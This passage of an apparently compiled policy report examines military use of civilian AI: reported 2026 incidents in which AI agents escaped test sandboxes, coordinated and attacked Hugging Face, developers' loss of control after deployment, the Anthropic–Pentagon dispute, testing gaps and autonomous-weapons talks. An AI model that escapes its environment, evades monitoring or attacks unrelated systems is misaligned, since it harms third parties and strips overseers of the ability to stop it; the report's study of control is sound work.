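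The explanation is less convincing for what the agents did after they escaped. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment beforehand, but the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about. A careful manager could have predicted that an agent might escape, but it would have been much harder to predict that hundreds of agents with separate tasks would divide up the work, follow one another's orders and attack a company unrelated to most of those tasks. A manager could also hardly have predicted that some agents would refuse to take part because they considered it unethical.

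It also matters whether a company can correct a mistake once it knows about it. According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint describes another escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. An agent in a training run left its isolated environment and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before anyone stepped in. If this is accurate, detection time had fallen from days to minutes, and the weak point was now how long it took to stop the run.

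The two explanations are compatible. Whether the cause was a wrong setting or a surprising interaction does not affect the claim that developers lose control, because in both cases the developer could not steer or stop the agents in time. The cause does matter greatly to the claim that combinations are unpredictable. The warnings in May and the transponder problems in earlier exercises show that at least part of what happened was foreseeable.

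### A sample of failures

These cases show that such losses of control occur, but they can't be used to estimate how often. Investigators write inquiry reports about failures, not about a Patriot unit that correctly ignored a passing Tornado or a cyber operation that ended as planned.

The count of failures is incomplete as well. Two of the organisations that Claude entered had not noticed, and might never have found out if Anthropic had not looked. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control but had told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK notes that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the attack on Hugging Face the most severe activity of this kind that the company has found so far, so a typical incident is probably milder. Armed forces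 may also have had incidents that remain secret.

Most of the cases also involve no more than two of the technologies in question. The Patriot combined automation with a communications network, Stuxnet and NotPetya were cyber tools without AI, and the agents of 2026 combined AI with cyber capabilities. None of them involved human enhancement.

No accident that combined AI, a cyberattack and an enhanced soldier appears to be on public record. The nearest case involved a stimulant, but neither AI nor a cyberattack. In April 2002, an American F-16 pilot dropped a laser-guided bomb on Canadian soldiers who were holding a firing exercise near Kandahar, Afghanistan, killing four and wounding eight. He was tired, and both he and the pilot of a second F-16 had taken dextroamphetamine, which the US Air Force issued for long flights. Their lawyers argued that the drug might have impaired their judgement,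 which the Air Force rejected. The pilots also said that nobody had told them about the exercise, so a failure to pass on information could explain the deaths as well as the drug could.

It is also uncertain how well the results of these civilian tests apply to military use. OpenAI and Anthropic had told their agents to break into computers and had left out some of the usual safeguards, so the results have little bearing on an AI model that sorts an army's spare parts. They are more relevant to a military cyber unit, which would also want agents that attack persistently and do not refuse. Such a unit would aim its agents at real targets from the start, and if an agent attacked the wrong one, the victim might be unable to tell the mistake from a deliberate attack.

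## Civilian AI in military service and what its developers can still control

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own models in their cyber tests, so they could end a test once they knew something was wrong. A company that supplies a model to an army usually gives up part of that ability. How much it gives up depends on how the model reaches the army.

### From a contract to a classified network

Claude, Anthropic's language model, is the best documented case of civilian AI entering military service, because Anthropic and the Pentagon have fought over it in court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what Anthropic can still do once the military has the model. Most of the technical facts come from a statement by an Anthropic manager, but the government had the chance to rebut them and did not.

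**The contract** sets the limits on military use. Ordinary customers get Claude with three protections: training to follow human values, software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy they must accept. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without human involvement. Anthropic cannot enforce this policy by technical means, so it must either rely on the Pentagon to keep its word or go to court.

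**An integrator** then builds the model into a larger system. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a special version of the model, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new version with prompts that imitate real tasks, without Anthropic running or supervising the tests. At this stage, Anthropic knows how it trained the model, but others decide which data and tools to connect to it.

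Because the data is classified, Anthropic can see almost nothing of what happens next, including the prompts. Claude Gov includes software that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't intervene. The company also can't alter the model or shut it down.

**Adaptation by the user** is the last step. Military staff may write standing instructions for the model, give it access to databases, or let it operate other software. A model that Anthropic tested for reading documents could become, unchanged, part of a system for choosing targets that only the military can test.

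Developers have even less control over open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers.

| What the developer can do | Claude as a commercial service | Claude Gov on military systems | A model with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| See how people use it | Yes, through monitoring software | No | No |
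| Limit its use | By training, monitoring and contract | By training and contract | By training, which users can partly undo, and by licence |
| Update it | Yes | Only by supplying a new model, which the Pentagon tests first | Only by publishing a new version, while old copies remain |
| Switch it off | Yes, by closing the account | No, but it can stop supplying new versions | No |

The developer of Claude Gov has therefore lost two of the four abilities that make up control in the narrow sense, stopping the model and recalling it. It can no longer steer the model during use, but it has already steered it through training. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem when they heard about it. Limits that a company trains into a model remain wherever the model is used,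 even where nobody from the company can check whether they make sense.

The developer's loss of control also harms the military, because a fault stays in the model until a new version replaces it. Suppose staff ask a model 10,000 questions a day and a newly discovered fault spoils one answer in 1,000. A company that hosts the model and corrects the fault within a day limits the damage to ten bad answers. If the company first has to train a new model and the military has to approve it, and this takes 60 days, staff will receive 600 bad answers unless somebody warns them. However, the state also benefits if nobody can change the model from outside, because neither the supplier nor an intruder in the supplier's network can then tamper with it during an operation.

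### Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video with machine learning. Google worked on it, but after thousands of its employees protested, the company announced in 2018 that it would not renew the contract. Google controlled its own participation but not the project, which continued with other contractors. Palantir, a data analysis company, built what became the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen and helps staff find and choose targets.

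Maven contains several kinds of model. Image recognition models mark possible vehicles or buildings, while a language model can summarise reports and suggest priorities. Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to classified networks, and the Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Claude was part of Maven during the war with Iran. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, also says that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran after its talks with the company collapsed.

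These reports show that a civilian model was used in a war, but almost nothing about how it performed. The public can't tell which suggestions came from Claude, which came from another model, or how many the staff rejected. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, so it could not answer these questions either. Public records might never show that the model caused a wrong strike or helped to prevent a strike.

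### The dispute over Claude

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

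Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei said he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

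Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, argued that the restrictions gave Anthropic an "operational veto". He said the company had stated in a meeting that the Pentagon would have to call it in real time to request an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Michael did not name any step the company had taken to stop this use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it.

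On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and in March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. On 4 March, after the Pentagon had signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

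The two designations led to two lawsuits with opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside one of the designations. The law behind it concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and she found no reason to expect sabotage from a supplier that openly insisted on its contract terms. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

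In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that Anthropic's motive is irrelevant. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" that the company's intentions were noble.

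The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She wrote in her dissent that the law is not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

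The rulings disagree much less on the narrower question of what Anthropic controls. Michael had first warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but the Pentagon dropped this argument in both cases. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says that the Washington court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Lin looked mainly at what the company can do after delivery, which is almost nothing, while the Washington majority looked mainly at the extensive work it does beforehand.

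The remaining worry, that Anthropic might hide something in a future version, has some basis, because testers cannot try every prompt and a model that passes their tests could still behave badly on a rare one. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The worry therefore applies to any company that might sell the Pentagon a replacement, and the question is whom officials trust. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), two of the Washington judges suggested at the hearing that the unpredictability of AI tools, together with distrust of the supplier, could justify an exclusion. On that view, the state can consider a developer dangerous even if the developer has lost control of its model after delivery, because the state cannot fully predict the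 model either.

The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse Pentagon demands. On 18 November, the government urged the court to decline (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the same court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. That ban does not cover other federal agencies.

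Michael said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, and that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His account of the terms is hard to reconcile with the rest of the record. RedState, which is sympathetic to the administration, says the company permitted weapons development, and the policy described in the California ruling lists only autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as uses Anthropic refused to allow.

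### What other companies allow

Other companies have also loosened their rules on military work:

- OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024. It reached an agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, just as Anthropic's talks failed.
- Google promised in 2018, after the protests over Maven, not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025.
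- Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors.

All three changes went in the direction governments wanted. A usage policy is therefore a weak long-term control, because the company can rewrite it when the market or the government changes. The companies may have had good reasons, such as believing that democracies need the best technology, but nobody outside can hold them to their earlier promises.

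OpenAI's agreement suggests another way for developers to keep some control. The company said it had accepted all lawful uses, but that its model would run only in the cloud, with safety software managed by OpenAI and security-cleared employees involved. If this works as described, OpenAI has given up some contractual limits but kept more technical ones than Anthropic had. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff. He was a competitor who had just lost the business, and outsiders cannot inspect the software, so neither company's description is conclusive.

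### Models that anyone can download

Companies that publish their models' weights cannot choose their military users. In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. They had used military material to adapt an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters into ChatBIT, a tool meant to collect intelligence and answer questions that arise in military decisions.

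Meta said that any such use was unauthorised and against its policy, but it had no user account to close or logs to check. The public learned of the project because the researchers published a paper about it, which an army that wanted to keep such work secret would not do.

The case shows that a developer can lose control of who uses a model, but it provides much less evidence about military effects. The researchers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some other models, but they did not explain how they measured this or say whether the army had put ChatBIT into service. They trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogues, and a Meta research executive doubted that so little material could add much ability. She had an interest in playing the matter down, but her point is reasonable.

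Openness can also increase a state's control. An army that holds a model's weights can run it without an internet connection, study it for as long as it likes and keep it even if the developer goes bankrupt or objects to a war. A small country that fears dependence on an American company may therefore prefer an open model, even if it is somewhat weaker. But its opponents can study the same model and look for inputs that mislead it.

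### Competence and control

Governments once paid for many of the most important technologies and had a large say in how they developed. FitzGerald and Parziale (2017) argue in *As technology goes democratic, nations lose military control* that this influence has shrunk because developers now care more about hundreds of millions of civilian users than about a few armies. A government may still depend on a company's engineers even if it dislikes the company's terms.

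Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, describe a trade-off between companies' competence and the state's control over them. The state has control when it can prevent poor work and the unwanted development or use of technology. Highly competent companies are useful but hard to control. Strict oversight increases control but reduces the independence and speed that make these companies useful.

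According to their theory, the state's choice depends on how fast the technology is changing and how intensely the state competes with its rivals. Fast change makes private expertise more valuable, and intense rivalry makes control more important.

| Technological change | Rivalry between states | What the state is expected to do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | Pool its resources with those of companies |
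| Strong | Moderate | Rely on voluntary guidelines and leave companies largely alone |
| Moderate | Strong | Build up its own expertise so that it can do without companies |
| Strong | Strong | Impose strict rules, with monitoring and penalties |

The United States in 2026 belongs in the last row, with rapid progress in AI and intense rivalry with China. The Pentagon's uniform contract clause and its penalty for Anthropic look much like the strict rules the theory predicts, and the drawback of those rules also looks much like the one it predicts. Hegseth ordered his department to remove Claude after telling Anthropic that the model had "exquisite capabilities". Weeks later, government officials were discussing with the company how to use Mythos, its new model for finding and repairing weaknesses in software.

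One dispute cannot confirm the theory, especially as personal anger and party politics also played a part. Johansen and Kruck developed the theory to explain why US policy on autonomous weapons has kept changing over several decades. They expect no stable solution, because any approach a government chooses will leave it dissatisfied with either the companies' competence or its own control.

The trade-off also explains why a developer's loss of control is not always a problem for the public. If Anthropic cannot shut down Claude Gov, the Pentagon can rely on it more. But when one side loses control, the other does not always gain it, because both lose some if they don't share what they know about the model.

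### Who should set the limits

One argument for letting developers bind military users is that a company that has watched a model fail in thousands of tests knows its weak points better than a new customer does. Amodei justified his proposals to the Pentagon this way. Another argument is that laws change slowly. If a government may do anything lawful, and lawmakers have not yet considered what AI makes possible, a contract may be the only limit. A company is also normally free to refuse a sale, and a restriction stated openly in advance gives the customer time to look elsewhere.

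The case for elected governments starts from accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted by MeriTalk, said military authority belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even without meaning any harm. A company's values may also be worse than the government's. People who welcome Anthropic's limits might not accept a supplier that refused to help defend an ally because it hoped to sell in the attacker's market.

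How much weight a developer's limit deserves depends on whether it concerns a technical or a political question. Whether Claude can reliably distinguish a soldier from a farmer is a technical question, so the developer's warning deserves great weight, but the limit should lapse if tests show that the model has become good enough. How much a state may watch its citizens is mainly a political question, on which a company has no special authority. Congress would be the right body to answer it, but while Congress is silent, the executive decides. The executive also wants to use the technology, and its own lawyers are usually the first to say what is lawful.

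Whether a company's refusal amounts to a veto also depends on how easily the government can find another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other companies to choose from. If so, its refusal was only an inconvenience. "Veto" would fit better if the military had only one adequate model, or if a model unexpectedly refused an order during an operation. A government can reduce both dangers by keeping a second model ready and by testing for refusals before it relies on a model. It can do both without banning a company that states its terms openly.

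### From the military back to civilian life

Technology also moves from armies to civilians. WannaCry used a stolen American cyber tool, but the transfer more often happens through ordinary sales and research projects. For example, US intelligence agencies and soldiers used Palantir's software in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Los Angeles police later adopted it to connect records about people, vehicles and arrests.

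Some projects serve both military and civilian users from the beginning. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, writes about a Dutch research project on drone swarms for soldiers and emergency services. The same features that help find survivors after a disaster can help find targets. Longo observes that data, algorithms and categories migrate between the two uses, and argues that designers have to deliberately build in limits from the start. He also warns that if rescuers come to treat the people the swarm can detect as the people eligible for help, they may overlook those whose needs are hard to measure.

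The same software can perform very differently in a new setting. Suppose a model detects 90% of the vehicles it is meant to find and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a military convoy of 100 vehicles, half of them hostile, it would flag about 45 correctly and on average fewer than one wrongly, so nearly every alert would be right. In a city with 100,000 vehicles, ten of which the police want to find, a model with the same error rates would flag nine correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so more than 99% of its alerts would be false.

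The original developer may never learn of such a change, especially if an army passes the system on to a police force. The police may know only that the system worked well in war. Citizens also have rights against their own police that an enemy convoy does not have, so an error rate that a commander could accept may be unlawful in a city. A police force that takes over a military system therefore needs to test it again on its own streets and find out what its makers built it for and what data they used.

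## What laws, tests and reviews require, and what audits have found

An army usually has to put a new system through several legal and technical checks before soldiers may use it. No single check fully covers, for example, a headset that runs a commercial AI model, reads the wearer's pulse and connects to a military network, because lawmakers and officials wrote each check for a particular kind of product.

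### Which rule covers which part

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider, for example, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a specific military target. The United States is not party to the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires similar reviews. A missile that a soldier requests through the headset will have passed its review long ago. The headset and the AI model are not weapons in the ordinary sense, so it is unclear whether connecting them to the missile requires a new review.

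A recent definition of autonomous weapons makes it harder to decide what a review should examine. It comes from government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. In September 2026 they described such a weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can find, select and attack a target without human intervention. Earlier drafts had referred to "functionally integrated" components. Aurel Sari explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the older wording would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, a sensor might count as part of the weapon, and so might need an Article 36 review, merely because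 it can contribute to choosing a target. The experts' chair thought the meaning had not changed. Sari doubts this, and adds that the parts of a networked weapon may change from one situation to another, so reviewers cannot always know in advance what they should examine.

A headset whose wearer approves every strike would probably fall outside this definition, because a person intervenes. US Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, has a similar gap. Its 2023 version requires realistic tests and designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most weapons that select and attack targets on their own, once before development and again before fielding. But weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected don't need this approval, and the directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms or cyber capabilities.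 An AI agent that breaks into an enemy's network could therefore avoid senior review, and so could a headset that only suggests targets.

The rules for human enhancement mainly protect volunteers in research. In US military trials, an independent board has to approve the study, participants have to give informed consent, and their superiors are not allowed to influence the decision. After the dispute over the Gulf War pills, Congress decided in 1998 that only the president may waive soldiers' consent to an unapproved drug. Research rules largely stop applying once the army issues a device as ordinary equipment. The FDA regulates medical devices, but whether a product counts as one depends mainly on its intended use. A pulse sensor may count if it is meant to detect heat illness, but may not if it only determines how many alerts the display shows. Lawyers also disagree about whether Article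 36 applies to enhanced soldiers. As a result, there might be no one who reviews the link from the soldier's body to the AI model.

A US military system needs a cyber security approval called an authorisation to operate. Specialists assess the system inside a defined boundary, and a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If the headset's assessors leave the AI model outside their boundary, and the model's assessors never see the headset, the model's response to a false message from the network may go unchecked. The assessment also concentrates on intruders, leaks and outages, so a model that gives bad advice over a secure network could still pass.

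Export controls determine who may receive a technology, but not whether it is safe to combine with another. A headset with thermal sensors may need an export licence, whereas US rules generally don't cover published software, including the weights of open models. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew them in May before companies had to comply. A foreign army could buy the headset under licence, download a model and combine the two without any exporting state examining the combined system.

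The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force later adopts such a system, the Act applies. A company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU also keeps its duties under the Act. For the most powerful models, these include assessing severe risks and reporting serious incidents. But a company is unlikely to learn of an incident on a classified network if it can't see what happens there.

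### Approval for one version

Even a review of the whole combination would apply only to the version the reviewers examined. If suppliers changed the AI model six times a year, the headset's software four times and the network's software 12 times, the system would change 22 times a year, or about once every 17 days. If a realistic trial took 90 days to prepare, run and analyse, the system would change about five times before the results were ready.

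Rare faults take even longer to rule out. If a system makes no dangerous error in *n* independent, realistic tests, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. This follows from finding the error rate *p* that would leave only a 5% chance of *n* faultless tests:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small

If a system makes no dangerous errors in 3,000 tests, its rate of such errors is probably below 0.1%. If soldiers use it 10,000 times a day, it could still make up to ten dangerous errors a day. After an update, testers also have to decide how many of the 3,000 tests still apply to the new version.

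Updates can change a model's behaviour considerably. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at distinguishing prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% in the March version to 51% in the June version, about as good as guessing. The researchers traced part of the decline to the June version's weaker response to an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved on the same task over the same period.

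*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed experimentally that updating an AI system can hurt the performance of the team using it, even when the update makes the system more accurate overall. This can happen when the update introduces errors in cases where people have learned to trust the system. An army that tested the new model without its users would see the gain in accuracy but miss any drop in team performance.

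Freezing the software would leave known security holes open, and an enemy could still repaint its vehicles until the model no longer recognised them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that performance can drift after deployment, and that current certification procedures, developed for conventional weapons, offer little guidance on how to measure such problems. They propose extra oversight for systems that both depend on machine learning with risks such as drift or misidentification and contribute to targeting or advice on lethal force, whether or not a person approves the attack.

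A headset that suggested targets would meet both criteria, so this proposal covers a case that the senior review under the US directive can miss. A separate model that only interpreted the wearer's pulse might not meet the criteria, even if it caused the display to hide an alert about an approaching vehicle.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The US directive already requires new tests after changes, including regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that an update has not broken anything. A computer can run thousands of these overnight, but it cannot repeat a 72-hour exercise with an infantry company.

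The FDA lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI describe in advance which changes they plan to make and how they will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024, so it is too early to know whether patients are as safe as they would be if each change needed separate approval. An army could use such a plan for new map symbols, but it would be wise to repeat a trial with soldiers if an update changed which targets or alerts they see.

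Limiting connections reduces the number of interactions that testers have to consider. Air traffic control, which is divided into separate sectors, suggests that this can work for decades. But OpenAI and Anthropic both wrongly believed that their agents had no internet access, so testers can't assume that a limit works. They have to try to get around it, preferably using the agents it will later restrict.

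Most of the evidence for monitoring comes from looking back at failures. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring software would have given early warning of the break-in at Hugging Face. The company is judging its own product, but independent researchers could test the estimate on the stored records. Monitoring also needs someone with the authority to act at once, and such a person was apparently missing in the later escape that California describes.

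Recall works best when one organisation can reach every copy. In November 2023, the driverless taxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars after one dragged a pedestrian. Cruise operated the cars itself and had already taken them off the road. Anthropic could not recall Claude Gov this way, so the Pentagon would have to withdraw a faulty version itself. Keeping the previous version ready is a simple precaution, provided the headset and network still work with it.

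None of these examples comes from a military system that combines AI, human enhancement and cyber technologies. There also appears to be no public data comparing accident rates between armed forces that use these remedies and those that don't.

### What audits have found

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported that nearly every weapons programme it tested in the 2014 financial year had significant cyber vulnerabilities, including outdated software. GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017 and reached a similar conclusion in 2018. In one test, the team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Another team found that a programme had corrected only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment. Some programme officials dismissed the results as unrealistic. GAO thought the known weaknesses were a fraction of the total, because testers had not examined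 every system or tried every kind of attack.

Public audits contain much less about AI. In 2023, GAO found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying it. The Pentagon issued a manual for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, but about five months later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply reduced the office that oversees such tests.

Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's weapons testing office, DOT&E, to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). He expected to save $300 million a year. By September 2025 the office was back up to 45 posts, still 64% fewer than before the order. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in one year, partly for harmless reasons,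 such as completed tests and cancelled programmes.

The gap is widest among programmes on the Pentagon's faster acquisition route, which the Army also used for its earlier headset. As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, although it had received $10.6 million in the 2024 financial year to oversee more of them. Its staff told GAO that each of them now handled more programmes, often outside their field. They also said the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which is needed to assess a headset that depends on a radio network.

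GAO concluded in June 2026 that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case in which this had happened. Such a case would be hard to find because, without proper testing, a weapon's faults go undocumented.

The public can now see less of the testing that remains. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has stopped publishing weapons test results. Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, which relays an article in the magazine Responsible Statecraft, says the Pentagon also moved 25 years of annual reports from public view to an internal network. The Pentagon argued that opponents could use AI to combine unclassified details into a map of American weaknesses.

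That danger is plausible, but outsiders also learned from the reports that soldiers had performed worse with the Army's earlier headset. Even if DOT&E tests the successor thoroughly, the public may never see the results. The proposed 2027 budget would also cut DOT&E's funding by two thirds.

### International talks in 2026

The third international summit on responsible military AI took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration, and that the United States and China did not. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the previous summit's document in 2024. The 2026 declaration's principles are voluntary and cover human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training.

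The CCW talks are narrower, covering only lethal autonomous weapons, but they could lead to binding law. The experts who wrote the definition in September also agreed on elements for a future instrument. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, their chair told a preparatory meeting that these elements include human judgement and control, and a requirement that the weapons' anticipated effects can be understood. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch objects that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version dropped references to design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

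These accounts are compatible, since a weapon's users may understand its general effects without being able to trace a particular error. Still, dropping design and development is a serious loss for combined systems, because engineers decide which parts can influence each other before a commander uses the system.

The Review Conference, held every five years, met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating rules for autonomous weapons. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. The parties agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The group of experts will draft the instrument and may recommend whether it should be binding, according to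 Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) describes this as an agreement to open formal negotiations, and names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding result. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), however, regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument.

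Support for binding rules is nevertheless broad. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties in favour of negotiations, about 55% of the total. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a higher figure from the middle of the conference, but it counts support for a binding instrument rather than for negotiations. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution on negotiating an instrument. None of these majorities was enough under the consensus rule.

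### Binding bans or national rules

The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. After the conference, it argued that AI systems had shown in 2026 that they could act beyond the control of those who develop, test or use them. This argument applies the lesson of incidents such as the one at Hugging Face to weapons, which is reasonable as a warning, although the agents in those incidents were not controlling weapons.

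Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls for a treaty with binding rules before autonomous weapons become entrenched in military practice. Collingridge described how hard it is to control a technology once it is entrenched. Austria warned at the preparatory meeting that many different national approaches would undermine international law. A shared ban could also reduce the pressure to cut corners, because a government would have less reason to fear that a rival would field the same weapon first.

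Russia told the same meeting that existing law already applies fully to weapons with AI, that such weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. National rules have practical advantages, because a government can revise them when the technology changes and can require tests of its own systems without waiting for 127 other states. But it can also waive its own rules or dismiss the people who check them, as the cuts at DOT&E show. A treaty would make this harder, though probably not impossible.

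The history of arms treaties partly supports both sides. States banned blinding laser weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1995, before any army depended on them. Because the CCW requires consensus, supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines concluded a separate treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but trade in the mines fell sharply. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the leading military powers might likewise influence behaviour in peacetime but lose members when they feel threatened.

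Verification may be a bigger obstacle than the voting rule. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare AI with nuclear weapons. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 from a permitted missile that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can establish what an AI system will do, and explanations of neural networks based on their internal workings are not yet reliable enough to convince experts everywhere.

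Software updates add to this problem. Inspectors might confirm that a drone needs a person's approval before it attacks, but its owner could remove that requirement the next day without changing anything visible. National approvals have the same weakness, though a government can at least order its own forces to report every change.

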